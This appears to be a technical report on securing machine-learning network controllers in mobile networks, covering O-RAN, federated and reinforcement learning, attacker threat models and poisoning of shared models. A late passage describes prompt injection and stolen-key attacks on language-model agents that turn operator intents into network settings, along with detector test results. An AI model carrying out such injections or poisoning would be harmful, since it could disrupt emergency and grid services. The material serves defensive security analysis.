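# Securing Machine-Learning-Driven Network Management in High-Risk Environments

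## How learned models run a network, and what is at stake when they fail

Network management means continuously measuring a network and adjusting its settings to meet its service targets. In a mobile network, those settings include how far each antenna tilts, how much power it transmits, which cell a phone uses when several are in range, how much capacity each class of customer gets and which radios stay on overnight. Engineers have long chosen these values by hand or written fixed rules to choose them, and they often still do. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) note in *Cells on Autopilot* that operators typically still set the parameters that determine which cell a phone uses manually, based on experience, and rarely adapt them when conditions change.

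Machine learning replaces rules written by engineers with rules that software derives from data. It is attractive because a large network has too many cells, and traffic shifts too often, for people to tune each cell well. It also makes the network harder to secure, because anyone who can influence the data can influence the rules, and nobody can check a large learned model by reading it line by line. In a network that carries emergency calls or power-grid control traffic, a bad rule can hurt people.

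### The management loop

All network management runs in a loop. Software measures the state of the network, a person or a program decides whether to change a setting, a command makes the change, and the next measurements show the effect. For example, a small base station on the edge of a town has coverage that overlaps that of a larger neighbour. Every few minutes it records how many phones it serves, what share of its capacity they use and how busy the neighbour is. At two in the morning, it is serving only three phones. A person or a program must decide whether to put the station to sleep, which means handing those phones to the neighbour and powering down the radio until demand returns. Sleeping saves electricity, but if the decision is wrong, people nearby get a slow connection or none at all.

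Operators already leave decisions of this kind to software. Magnus Ojert of the equipment maker Samsung said AI had cut energy use at Verizon, the US operator, by 15% by turning radios on and off as traffic changed, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Wireless Giants*. He thought savings could reach 35%. Both figures come from the seller, but they explain why the idea is appealing.

A learned model in the loop may only forecast the next hour's traffic and leave the decision to a fixed rule, such as "sleep if the forecast is below five phones". Or it may make the decision itself, or check measurements for signs of a fault. A fixed rule can limit the damage from a bad forecast, for instance by never letting two neighbouring stations sleep at once, but a model that issues commands directly has no such limit unless engineers add one.

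It also matters whether the control loop is open, meaning the model recommends a change and an engineer applies it, or closed, meaning the software applies the change without waiting for a person.

### Controllers, core analytics and slices

O-RAN is an open architecture for the radio access network (RAN), which is made up of a mobile network's base stations and the equipment that controls them. It lets software from different vendors control base stations through standard interfaces. In their survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how O-RAN divides a base station into a radio unit at the mast, a distributed unit that handles tasks such as sharing out the radio channel, and a central unit that manages connections. Two platforms above these units, called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), host the control applications. The table groups the applications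 by speed, as the survey does, and its last column adds a possible role for each in the sleep decision.

| Application | Where it runs | Time for one loop | What it reads | Possible role in the sleep decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | More than 1 second | Network-wide data and history | Learns the weekly traffic pattern and sets the hours when a station may sleep |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Fresh telemetry, and policies from rApps | Steers the last phones to the neighbour |
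| dApp (so far a research proposal) | Distributed or central unit | Less than 10 milliseconds | Local radio data | Reacts to a sudden change on the radio channel |

KPI telemetry, the stream of key performance indicators such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength, reaches the near-real-time RIC over the E2 interface, and xApps send their commands back over it. Slower management data travel over the O1 interface to the operator's management system, which contains the non-real-time RIC. An rApp there can then send policies and supplementary information to the xApps over the A1 interface. A false measurement on E2 can therefore cause an xApp to make a bad decision within a second. A false policy on A1 can also cause bad decisions, even when the xApps' measurements are accurate.

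In practice, rApps often run at intervals well above the one-second minimum. RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) gives their typical interval as minutes to hours. Automation software used to come from the vendor that supplied the proprietary hardware, as Verizon observes in describing its own RIC, but independent developers can now write it for an open platform. This gives operators more choice, but they must also decide which outside code may affect their radios.

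Learned models can also run in the core network, which sits behind the base stations and handles subscribers and sessions. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the mobile standards, defines a network data analytics function (NWDAF) for the 5G core. The NWDAF collects data from other core functions and from the management system, and supplies them with statistics and predictions about function load, device movement and abnormal device behavior. Other functions subscribe to this output and act on it. The NWDAF does not reroute traffic itself, so a corrupted prediction does harm through the functions that use it. Later releases of the standard separate the part that trains models from the part that runs them, and Release 18 lets several NWDAFs train a model jointly.

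Many of these decisions concern slices. A slice is a share of the network's resources that the operator reserves for one class of service, with its own guarantees. One set of masts may carry a slice for ordinary phones, another for factory sensors and a third for ambulances. The service level agreement (SLA) states the performance that the operator guarantees to a customer or a slice, such as a minimum bitrate or a maximum delay. In the sleep example, a station with only three idle phones at two in the morning can reasonably power down, unless one of them belongs to a paramedic and the neighbouring station cannot meet the ambulance slice's guarantee at that spot.

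### Training one model at many sites

A single base station records few unusual nights, so a model that forecasts load or controls when stations sleep benefits from data from many stations. Copying every station's records to a central server is the simplest way to pool them, but the records can reveal customers' movements, sending them uses network capacity, and in a shared network they may belong to different companies. Federated learning keeps the raw data at each site and trains one shared model from updates that many sites, called participants, compute and send.

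Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current shared model to the participants. Each of them trains it further on local records, which alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and returns the altered parameters. The server combines them by a formula, the aggregation rule, and the next round begins. The standard rule is federated averaging, in which the shared model is the weighted sum of the participants' models:

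w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters that participant k returns, nₖ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total over all participants in the round. Suppose three stations hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and after local training one parameter is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 at the respective stations. The shared value becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. Equivalently, the rule adds the weighted sum of the participants' changes to the previous shared model. People usually call these changes "updates".

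The formula does not check the quality of what participants send. The server receives wₖ without the records used to produce it, and it commonly has only the participant's own report of nₖ. A station with a broken counter is therefore weighted by the same rule as one that works properly.

The parameters from honest stations also diverge, because each station trains on data from its own surroundings. A station beside a stadium, for example, carries different evening traffic from one in a village. Such uneven data, known as non-IID, slow training and can leave the shared model mediocre everywhere. They also make it hard to tell an unusual participant from a malicious one.

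### Learning from reward

Federated learning determines where a model is trained but not what it learns from. A forecaster can learn the right answer from past records because they show how much traffic actually came. A sleep controller's records don't show the right action, because they don't include what would have happened had the station stayed awake. With reinforcement learning, the controller instead learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them.

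Reinforcement learning needs four elements. The state is what the controller observes, here the station's load, the neighbour's load and the hour. The action is to sleep or stay awake. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the energy saved minus a penalty for each user who loses service. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions.

In Q-learning, a standard method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the controller keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The estimate stands for the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

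Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this update, r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that followed. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In each state the controller takes the action with the highest Q, except for an occasional random choice that lets it discover better actions. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes Q, and the method is called deep Q-learning.

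Suppose the estimate is 4 for sleeping on a quiet night and 3 for staying awake, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The station sleeps, earns a reward of 2, and wakes in a state whose best action has a value of 5. The bracket is 2 + 4.5 − 4 = 2.5, so the estimate for sleeping rises to 4.25. The next night, the neighbour fails while the station is asleep, users lose service, and the reward is −10. With the same following state, the bracket is −10 + 4.5 − 4.25 = −9.75, and the estimate falls to about 3.28. This is still above 3, so the station sleeps again the following night. The policy would change only after a second failure, which would lower the estimate to about 2.4.

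The numbers are invented, but a controller of this kind does learn which actions cause harm by trying them. Network engineers therefore move its early mistakes off the live network. *AI*, an article by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson on reinforcement learning in mobile networks, describes using a digital twin, a model of the network on which the controller can make its erratic first attempts. The twin can be a simulator, which captures general trade-offs from hypothetical scenarios, or an emulator, which replicates part of the actual network and is more accurate. The controller then moves to the live network, where it can continue to learn with limited experimenting. A twin protects the public only from mistakes in the situations it models, and it may not model the failed neighbour.

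The same article describes a flaw in the obvious reward, which counts only a station's own energy use and users. Under that reward, a station scores well by sleeping and shifting its traffic to a neighbour. Ericsson's engineers therefore also scored each change in a cell by its effect on the nearest neighbouring cells. Whoever writes the reward decides what the controller will sacrifice, and if they leave something out, the controller can appear to perform well for a long time.

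### Base stations that share what they learn

Federated reinforcement learning combines the two methods. Each base station runs its own loop of state, action and reward to improve its own copy of the Q estimates. At intervals it sends its parameters to a server, which averages them with the formula above and sends the result back to every station. Here nₖ counts the steps the station learned from instead of examples. Traffic records stay at each station, but averaging can still make a station's policy more cautious about a neighbour's failure when only other stations have experienced one. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026), a survey, includes federated versions of deep Q-learning among its terms. The worked case later on covers experiments on sleep control.

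Averaging can also override caution that one station has learned. Suppose a station beside a stadium has learned a value of −2 for sleeping on a Saturday evening, while the village stations, with nine tenths of the experience, have learned a value of 4. In a table of Q values, the weighted average is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. If the value of staying awake is 3 at every station, the shared table now sends the stadium station to sleep. Designers can reduce this problem by letting each station adjust the shared model to its own surroundings, or by describing the state in enough detail to distinguish a station beside a stadium from one in a village.

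The combination gives a defender more steps to trust. A wrong measurement at one station distorts that station's reward, which distorts its Q estimates, and averaging then spreads part of the distortion to stations whose own measurements were correct.

### What makes an environment high-risk

In most places a bad sleep decision means a slow video. A high-risk environment is a setting where network failure can endanger people or essential services, and it has four properties that bear on security. (Legal definitions of high risk draw the line in their own ways, a matter for the section on testing and approval.)

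Assessment starts with the harm an outage could cause, because that harm determines how much assurance is enough. A service-level agreement (SLA) typically compensates customers for lost service with money, which cannot make up for the harm to a patient whose ambulance went to the wrong street.

People also have little time to correct a mistake. An engineer might need a minute to read an alarm and open the right screen, and in that minute a near-real-time loop that runs every 100 milliseconds makes 600 decisions. People therefore have to oversee such a loop by setting limits beforehand.

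Network equipment also stands in exposed places, such as roofs, roadsides and fields, where an intruder may reach it without passing a guard. *What Telco Execs Really Think about AI-RAN in Their Networks* (Lycett, 2026) reports that Bruno Zerbib, chief technology officer of the French operator Orange, objects to plans to put costly AI processors at base stations, partly because they would sit in unprotected roadside cabinets in a market that has already suffered copper theft. His concern was the value of the hardware, but if the equipment in the cabinet also trains a shared model, an intruder may be able to influence how other stations behave.

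Finally, the operator may have limited means to shut the system down and retrain it. Retraining takes clean data, computing power and time, and the network has to be managed some other way in the meantime. An operator that has lost its manual tuning skills may manage it poorly.

These properties combine differently in different networks. An emergency network during a wildfire faces a surge of calls unlike anything in its training data, perhaps with several masts already without power, and it cannot go offline for repair while people are calling for help. A base station that learned its sleep policy on ordinary nights could be asleep when the fire reaches a neighbouring station. In an industrial network, such as a private 5G system at an electrical substation, the radio link may carry the trip signal from a protective relay to a circuit breaker, and that signal has to arrive within a fraction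 of a second. Engineers who suspect a fault in the learned controller cannot simply restart the network, because the grid depends on it. A military base station on a vehicle is the most exposed of the three. An enemy can block corrected models by jamming its link to the training server, or capture the vehicle with the model inside.

High-risk environments sometimes share a network with ordinary users. A public mobile network carries emergency calls alongside other traffic, and an operator may sell a hospital a network slice on the same masts that serve a shopping street. An optimiser bought to improve average download speed can therefore control a high-risk service, even if nobody mentioned that service during the purchase.

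### What operators run today

Operators have automated many network tasks but handed over full control of far fewer. In *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026. On a scale that rises to Level 5, 58% placed themselves at Level 2, partial autonomy, and 14% at Level 3, while 53% expected to be at Level 3 within two years. Ericsson, which sells rApps, commissioned the survey, and operators' forecasts of their own progress are weak evidence in any case. The modest figures for the present are easier to believe, and they fit Lycett's account, in which the applications in production are energy saving, anomaly detection and capacity planning, all run centrally. Executives on the industry panel he describes wanted to know why a model recommends a change, and which alternatives it evaluated,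 before the change reaches a live network. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, likewise describes AI agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and presents execution without human intervention as a longer-term ambition.

Closed loops do run in live networks. An engineering lead at a large North American operator told van der Lande and colleagues that when a site goes down, the system tilts the neighbouring cells to fill the gap and "we just let it run". In Japan, NTT DOCOMO put Nokia's AI-based optimisation platform into commercial operation on 19 June 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NTT DOCOMO Deploys Nokia MantaRay AutoPilot for AI-Optimization* (2026). RCR Wireless reported that AT&T had an outside developer's rApp on its live network by July 2025. However, rApps combine AI with hand-written policy rules, so an rApp does not necessarily rely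 on a learned model to make decisions. In TelecomLead's *MWC 2026*, the research firm Omdia says that many vendors claim to offer rApps, but only a few have demonstrated production-level deployments with O-RAN-compliant interfaces.

Verizon has announced the most ambitious plan of these operators. TeleSemana's *Verizon planea desplegar el controlador EIC de Ericsson en su red nacional* (2026) describes a national platform for rApps and a field deployment that ran autonomously around the clock, raising download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload speed by up to 8%. Most of the national rollout is still to come. Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* reports that the first installations are due to begin before the end of 2026.

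Other learned models work inside the base station and make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. Ericsson (2026) reports large-scale trials, on T-Mobile's live traffic, of a neural network that predicts radio conditions in real time so that the base station can adapt its transmissions. Ericsson (2026) tested the same feature on SoftBank's commercial network in August. *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, reports the company's estimate that about 60,000 nodes run AI of this general kind. The vendor's estimate does not separate full commercial use from trials.

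The best-described recent trial took place in greater Tokyo and is reported in de Looper's *Samsung's AI RAN optimizer boosts KDDI 5G speeds up to 52%* (2026). Over several months from late 2025, Samsung's optimiser tuned radio parameters in real time for each of hundreds of live cells run by the operator KDDI. By the companies' own measurements, peak-hour download throughput rose by 31% on average and by as much as 52% in dense urban areas. The companies published nothing on delay, dropped calls or failed handovers between cells, which would matter most to an ambulance service, and they have not explained how the system performs on traffic unlike its training data. De Looper also points out that an optimiser rewarded for total throughput could learn to favour busy cells over quiet rural ones, which would be the neighbour problem on a larger scale.

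Reinforcement learning is more common in research than in operation. Kirana and colleagues call it the preferred method for bringing machine learning into O-RAN, but much of that work stays in simulation, and the cell-selection agent of Illian and colleagues is a research prototype. It has, however, controlled live equipment. Ericsson describes a trial in Malaga in which a controller pretrained on a simulator adjusted the antenna tilt of 127 of the operator MásMóvil's 4G cells. The controller made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, with no expert filtering them, and kept learning from the results. Busy-hour download throughput rose by 12%. At Swisscom, in Switzerland, reinforcement learning cut the transmission power of 100 cells by 20% and raised throughput by 5.5%, but the power settings came entirely from an emulator, and engineers then loaded them into the network. An attacker could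 have steered the Malaga controller with false live rewards, whereas the Swiss settings depended on the data in the emulator.

Current commercial use is harder to establish. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* identifies the rApp in Verizon's field deployment as Ericsson's Cell Shaper, but the post was written with the help of ChatGPT, so this is only a lead. Ericsson's product catalogue says that the rApp uses reinforcement learning and automates every step through to the change itself, yet it marks the product "Closed loop: No". That conflicts with a deployment that ran autonomously day and night. The entry may be out of date, or Verizon may run a different configuration. Reinforcement learning has reached commercial products and at least a few live networks, but there is no public count of the cells it controls.

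There is even less evidence that operators use federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data. Telus, a Canadian operator, refers to a "federated AI model", but Lycett describes it as a layer on top of centralised data engineering, which sounds more like a way to divide work between teams. The 3GPP standard provides for joint training in the core network, but this does not show that operators use it. It is unclear whether any operator lets base stations train a live controller together, so anyone assessing a particular system needs to ask its vendor where training happens, who contributes to it and whether it continues after installation.

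## Deciding who could attack and what they can reach

Once an assessor knows where a model trains, who contributes to it and which settings it controls, the next step is to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, from what position, with what knowledge and to what end. Engineers need it before they choose defences, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For example, encrypting the E2 interface protects against someone who taps the cable, but not against an attack from an xApp that the operator installed.

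Working backwards from the harm helps identify possible attackers. For the small station on the edge of town, the worst outcome is that it sleeps while a paramedic depends on it. False measurements could make the station look idle, training could leave the policy wrong, or somebody could send the sleep command without going through the controller. Different people could cause each of these. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) describes each attacker under four headings common in security work: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. A network operator should add what the attacker must obtain first, since far more people can get a phone and a SIM card than a key to the data centre.

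### Positions inside and outside the network

The table lists seven attacker positions, based on the O-RAN threats that Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* and on what Apruzzese and colleagues say about devices and transmitters. How far each attacker gets depends on the operator's configuration.

| Position | What it can read | What it can change | What it needs first |
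|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user device | Its own connection, and published descriptions of similar models | Its traffic, and the signal quality or location it reports | A subscription and a device with modified software or settings |
| Radio transmitter nearby | Signals in the air around it | The interference and noise that base stations measure | Radio equipment, proximity and, for a precise attack, time to study the channel |
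| Compromised base station or training participant | Local records, its own E2 traffic and the current shared model | Its telemetry, its training data and the updates it sends | Physical or remote entry; falsifying the data alone takes less access |
| Malicious or hacked xApp | Telemetry it subscribes to, and more if permissions are loose | Commands to base stations, and its reports to other applications | Installation by the operator, or a flaw in an xApp already running |
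| Someone on an internal interface | Unprotected messages on that link | The content, timing or delivery of those messages | Access to the link or to equipment at one end, and weak authentication |
| Model supplier | Whatever data the operator shares for training | The model and its code before delivery | The operator's trust, or a break-in at an honest supplier |
| Insider | Designs, data and models within the person's access | Model logic, rewards, training data and limits | Existing credentials and a motive, or a colleague to deceive |

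An xApp can reach further than its permissions suggest. Ngo and colleagues describe a malicious xApp that floods base stations with subscription requests. Legitimate xApps then miss real-time measurements, and the near-real-time RIC's routing table begins to direct messages to the malicious xApp instead of the intended recipient. The attacker can therefore disrupt legitimate xApps and intercept messages without falsifying any measurements.

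xApps from different vendors may also ask for incompatible settings, and some mechanism has to choose between them. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) cites work by Banerjee and colleagues in which a malicious control function swayed that choice with false reports of how much each setting was worth to it. The same trick in O-RAN could raise false alarms about conflicts or block a legitimate action.

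The damage an intruder can do on the internal links depends on which one they reach. A device on the fronthaul, the connection between the radio unit and the distributed unit, can impersonate the master clock and disrupt synchronisation across the network. On A1, a hostile near-real-time RIC can corrupt the policies sent down to it. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, accept that open interfaces widen the attack surface but add that a modular network lets an operator isolate and patch one component without overhauling the rest.

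Entries in a threat model need enough detail for someone to dispute them. A tester can't act on "Hackers may compromise the RAN." A more useful entry would describe a thief who uses a cabinet key to get into one of the district's eight stations and keeps access for a week, until the next site visit. During that week, the thief can alter the station's load counters and the parameters it sends for training, and receives the shared model every round. A tester can reproduce that attack, and a field engineer who knows that site visits happen twice a year can correct the estimate of how long access lasts.

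### Goals, knowledge and the NIST taxonomy

Attackers in the same position may have different goals. One who wants an outage might put many stations to sleep at once, which engineers would notice within minutes. Another might degrade service slightly everywhere, which is harder to spot. A customer may only want an unfair share of capacity. An attacker seeking hidden access plants behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. One stealing customer records or the model itself would prefer that the network keep running normally.

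The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for this, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). For predictive models, the class that includes most of today's network controllers, it defines three objectives:

- **Availability breakdown** disrupts other people's timely and reliable use of the system. Outages and general degradation belong here.
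- **Integrity violation** makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. It covers unfair gains of capacity and hidden access through a backdoor.
- **Privacy compromise** leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

The index also lists supply-chain attacks under a separate heading, where a model that a supplier has poisoned is identified as NISTAML.051. Anyone copying identifiers into a risk register should check for corrections first, because NIST's web page for the taxonomy has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

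These categories describe only what happens to the model. A single wrong "sleep" decision is an integrity violation under NIST's definitions, but the paramedic experiences it as an outage. A threat model for a high-risk network should therefore record the effect on the service as well as the effect on the model.

Vassilev and colleagues also list six capabilities, which fit the positions in the table fairly well. A participant with falsified counters controls training data, as does, to a small degree, a phone whose traffic later enters the training set. A participant that sends altered updates controls the model, as does a supplier. User devices, transmitters and intruders on E2 control the data that the model receives in operation, which NIST calls testing data. Insiders and suppliers may control the source code. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and receive the model's predictions.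 The last item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

Listing capabilities this way shows where an attacker needs access at a second point. A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, so a supplier who has planted one still needs a way to present the trigger to the working model. An accomplice might be able to do this with an ordinary phone.

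Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to query the model, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Keeping the model secret protects less in federated learning than elsewhere, because the server sends the current parameters to every participant, and so to anyone who controls one station's software. Even where an outsider could not plausibly gain white-box knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues see a use for white-box tests, which measure how well the system withstands the worst case.

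### An attacker who breaks into nothing

NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. Apruzzese and colleagues disagree for 5G, because a subscriber cannot query a model inside the network and read its output. The network combines that output with other inputs before it acts, and the effect on the subscriber's phone comes from the network's response to all users at once.

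Apruzzese and colleagues describe a "myopic" attacker who owns one or more devices, knows from papers and technical reports some of the features the model probably uses, controls a few of those features, and guesses. They tried such guesses on six applications.

| Application | What the attacker altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting traffic flows for slicing | Packets and bytes sent by six devices, about 5% of the hosts | In operation, strong effects on three of the six devices and slight ones on the rest; in training, effects across the network once altered flows replaced at least half of the six devices' flows |
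| Estimating channel quality from other measurements | Reported signal strength, or the number of packets and bytes | False signal strength cut accuracy markedly; packets alone or bytes alone had no effect |
| Forecasting channel quality from past reports | One false report a minute for ten minutes, about 1% of the data | Growing error, much larger when the false value was zero than when it was close to the truth |
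| Recognising how a signal is modulated | Noise on 25 to 100 of 256 measurements | Strong noise defeated both models tested; the deep network suffered more than a simpler one |
| Allocating power among 20 users | The location that one device reported | The attacker gained about 3% in spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of bandwidth); others in its cell lost 3% to 20% |
| Choosing slices from the network's own KPIs | The hour and day of the request | No effect |

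The last system resisted attack because its important features, such as the permitted packet delay, came from inside the network, where a subscriber could not alter them. A defender can check any proposed controller by listing its inputs and marking those that a stranger's phone can influence.

The power case is hard to place in a taxonomy of attacks on models, because the model gave the correct answer for the locations it received and the harm came from a false location. Verifying the location would have helped, but making the model more robust would not. Two standard measures, removing the exposed features and training on altered examples, worked for the channel-quality estimates, but both require the defender to guess in advance what the attacker will alter. Defensive distillation, which retrains the model to make it less sensitive, failed to protect the traffic classifier.

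Stronger attackers do more damage. In an earlier study of the same power model, the attacker could move all 20 devices by centimetres. Spectral efficiency fell by up to 60% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and by up to 20% when it had query access. Still, the myopic attacker caused one neighbour a loss of about 20% with a single phone.

Apruzzese and colleagues got these results from prototypes they built on public data, with one model for nearly every application, and simulated the attacks by editing recorded or synthetic measurements. An operator's product will have different training data and may filter its inputs. Most of the results are prediction errors, and nobody measured dropped calls. Several operators told the researchers that the attacks were feasible, which is some evidence, though it is opinion. This position also matters less in a closed network. A stranger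 cannot easily get a subscription to a substation's private 5G system, but can walk into the public cell that also carries the ambulance slice.

### How many participants an attacker can hold

A threat model for federated learning needs to include the share of participants that the attacker controls. One captured base station in a group of 8 is 12.5% of the participants, and three in a group of 20 are 15%.

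In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider far smaller shares of compromised devices realistic when consumer devices train the model. They put the limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only corrupts the data on a device, and at 0.01% for one who breaks in and rewrites the updates. Leading attack papers assume 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard app, with its roughly one billion installations. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at roughly $25 each, or rent or build a botnet, then hide it from security software and update its code as the app changes.

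They found that even plain averaging held up fairly well at those shares. On CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with 0.1% of devices corrupting their data, and to 82.9% with 0.01% of them rewriting their updates. Accuracy fell further on another benchmark, Purchase, where rewritten updates cut it from 85.4% to 76.4%. Simple defences reduced the accuracy loss to 1% or less.

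None of this carries over to a group of eight stations. One compromised station is already 12.5% of the group, which is 1,250 times the limit for rewritten updates. More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of averaging to the way the server samples devices. If it picks 50 per round and 0.01% are compromised, a compromised device takes part in only about one round in 200. A group of eight stations would normally use all of them in every round, including any captured station. Shejwalkar and colleagues also find that under plain averaging, one device with rewritten updates can stop the model from learning as soon as the server selects it.

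Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss small groups, which they call "cross-silo" and define as 2 to 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals. They consider it impractical for an intruder to rewrite updates there, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and the intruder would have to keep access for a long time. They also found attacks using corrupted data completely ineffective in such groups, even against plain averaging.

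The argument is strong when the participants are regional data centres, or several operators that train together under contract. It is weaker for base stations, which are professionally maintained but lack a guarded building and may stand in roadside cabinets. The result on corrupted data is also less reassuring for them, because the false data in those tests came from some of an organisation's many users, while an attacker who controls a station's counters can falsify everything it records. It is therefore sensible to assume that an attacker has captured at least one participating base station in a high-risk network. Phones that train a model for the operator are closer to the consumer case.

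Counting captured stations can also understate the attacker's influence, because averaging does not weight all stations equally. In the earlier example with three stations, capturing one gives the attacker 10%, 30% or 60% of the weight in the result, depending on the station. The attacker may increase that share by overstating how many examples the station holds.

Stations also share weaknesses. If all eight run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets them into the other seven, and a contractor with remote access to a district can reach its stations without breaking into each cabinet. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that an insider who could reach 10% or more of an app's phones could probably control the training server as well. An aggregation rule gives no protection against someone who can change it. An operator should therefore plan different defences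 against the capture of a few stations and against a common failure that compromises all of them.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues describe several real cases of evasion, none of which involves a network controller. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not computed optimal changes. This evidence suggests that real attackers often guess, as the myopic attacker does.

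The documented attacks on machine-learning functions in mobile networks that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss come from research. They compare their own study with 17 others published between 2018 and 2021. They could not test a commercial system because non-disclosure agreements protected the equipment and researchers had no access to it.

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has attacked such a controller. Few networks gave a learned model full control until recently, so there has been little to attack. Some attacks would also leave no obvious trace. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose poisoned model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible, because it has no clean model to compare it with. An operator could likewise blame a slow cell on bad weather or a poor software release.

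Attackers may prefer easier methods. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a team controlling thousands of phones can make money from stolen passwords or ransomware without studying a training algorithm. This is a fair reason to doubt that criminals will attack a sleep controller. It has little bearing on a hostile state that wants an emergency network to fail on a particular day, and that risk cannot be estimated from the absence of past incidents.

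### Requests in ordinary language

Intent-based networking, used in some newer designs, adds a position that the table does not cover. An operator or business customer states a desired outcome, such as "keep delay below 20 milliseconds for the hospital", and software translates this intent into settings. That software is increasingly a language model, or an agent built on one that can also call network tools. According to *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025), current systems assume that intents are authentic, authorised and unaltered. They can check an intent's syntax and structure, but not whether someone has tampered with it.

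An attacker with a stolen API key, the credential that lets one program send requests to another, can submit harmful intents that look routine. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which hides instructions inside text that the language model processes for a legitimate purpose. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) warns that ordinary input checks have difficulty catching such instructions, and that if one foundation model drives every agent, a flaw in it affects the whole network. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) adds that one agent can impersonate another and that attackers can compromise the tools agents use.

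Markovic (2026) reports in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* that researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs tested detectors for the stolen-key case. They constructed 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. A filter built on 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious ones. An earlier detector that judges each request separately flagged roughly 50% to 60%. The team's own detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests, on the theory that the timing of requests would reveal an attack. One trained on labelled examples caught between 75% and 96% of the runs containing an attack, depending on how the attacker spaced the requests. Another, trained only on normal activity, did better in three of the four timing patterns but missed about a third of those runs when malicious requests came at a steady pace.

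The experiment measured detection on invented data and did not carry any attack through to a network. Markovic gives no false-alarm rates for the detectors that examine runs, and those rates would determine how much work engineers have reviewing alerts. A patient attacker could presumably also imitate a customer's usual timing.

Detection is a second line of defence. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), from the European project MARE, calls for strong authentication and for records that tie each intent to a verified identity, partly because untrained staff can submit a damaging intent by mistake. The damage also depends on how much freedom the software that translates intents has. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that choose from alternatives supplied by the controller from systems that generate their own configuration. An injected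 instruction can make the first kind choose the wrong alternative, but it may make the second kind produce any setting the software has permission to apply. Even a well-formed setting can exceed a shared quota or rest on contradictory observations.

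## How poisoned updates corrupt a shared model

An attacker who takes over one base station can disrupt service for people nearby. If the station also takes part in federated training, the damage can spread, because the server averages whatever the station sends into the model that every other station will run. Poisoning means corrupting training data, rewards or model updates so that the resulting model behaves badly. Several kinds of poisoning barely change the shared model's accuracy, so an operator who relies on accuracy to detect them may miss them.

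### What a participant can do

In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies a station's training records and leaves its software alone. Label flipping replaces correct labels with wrong ones, such as marking an attack on the network as ordinary traffic. Feature poisoning changes the measurements, such as packet counts, and keeps the labels. Either way, the station trains normally on false records, which limits how extreme its update can be. Many false records of all kinds lower accuracy everywhere, while false records about one rare situation may have no visible effect on overall accuracy.

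Model poisoning requires deeper access because the attacker rewrites the parameters that the station returns. These parameters don't have to match any records, so they can be of any size. A crude attack obviously ruins the shared model within a few rounds, while a careful one slows learning or gradually skews the model, which is hard to notice without a clean model for comparison.

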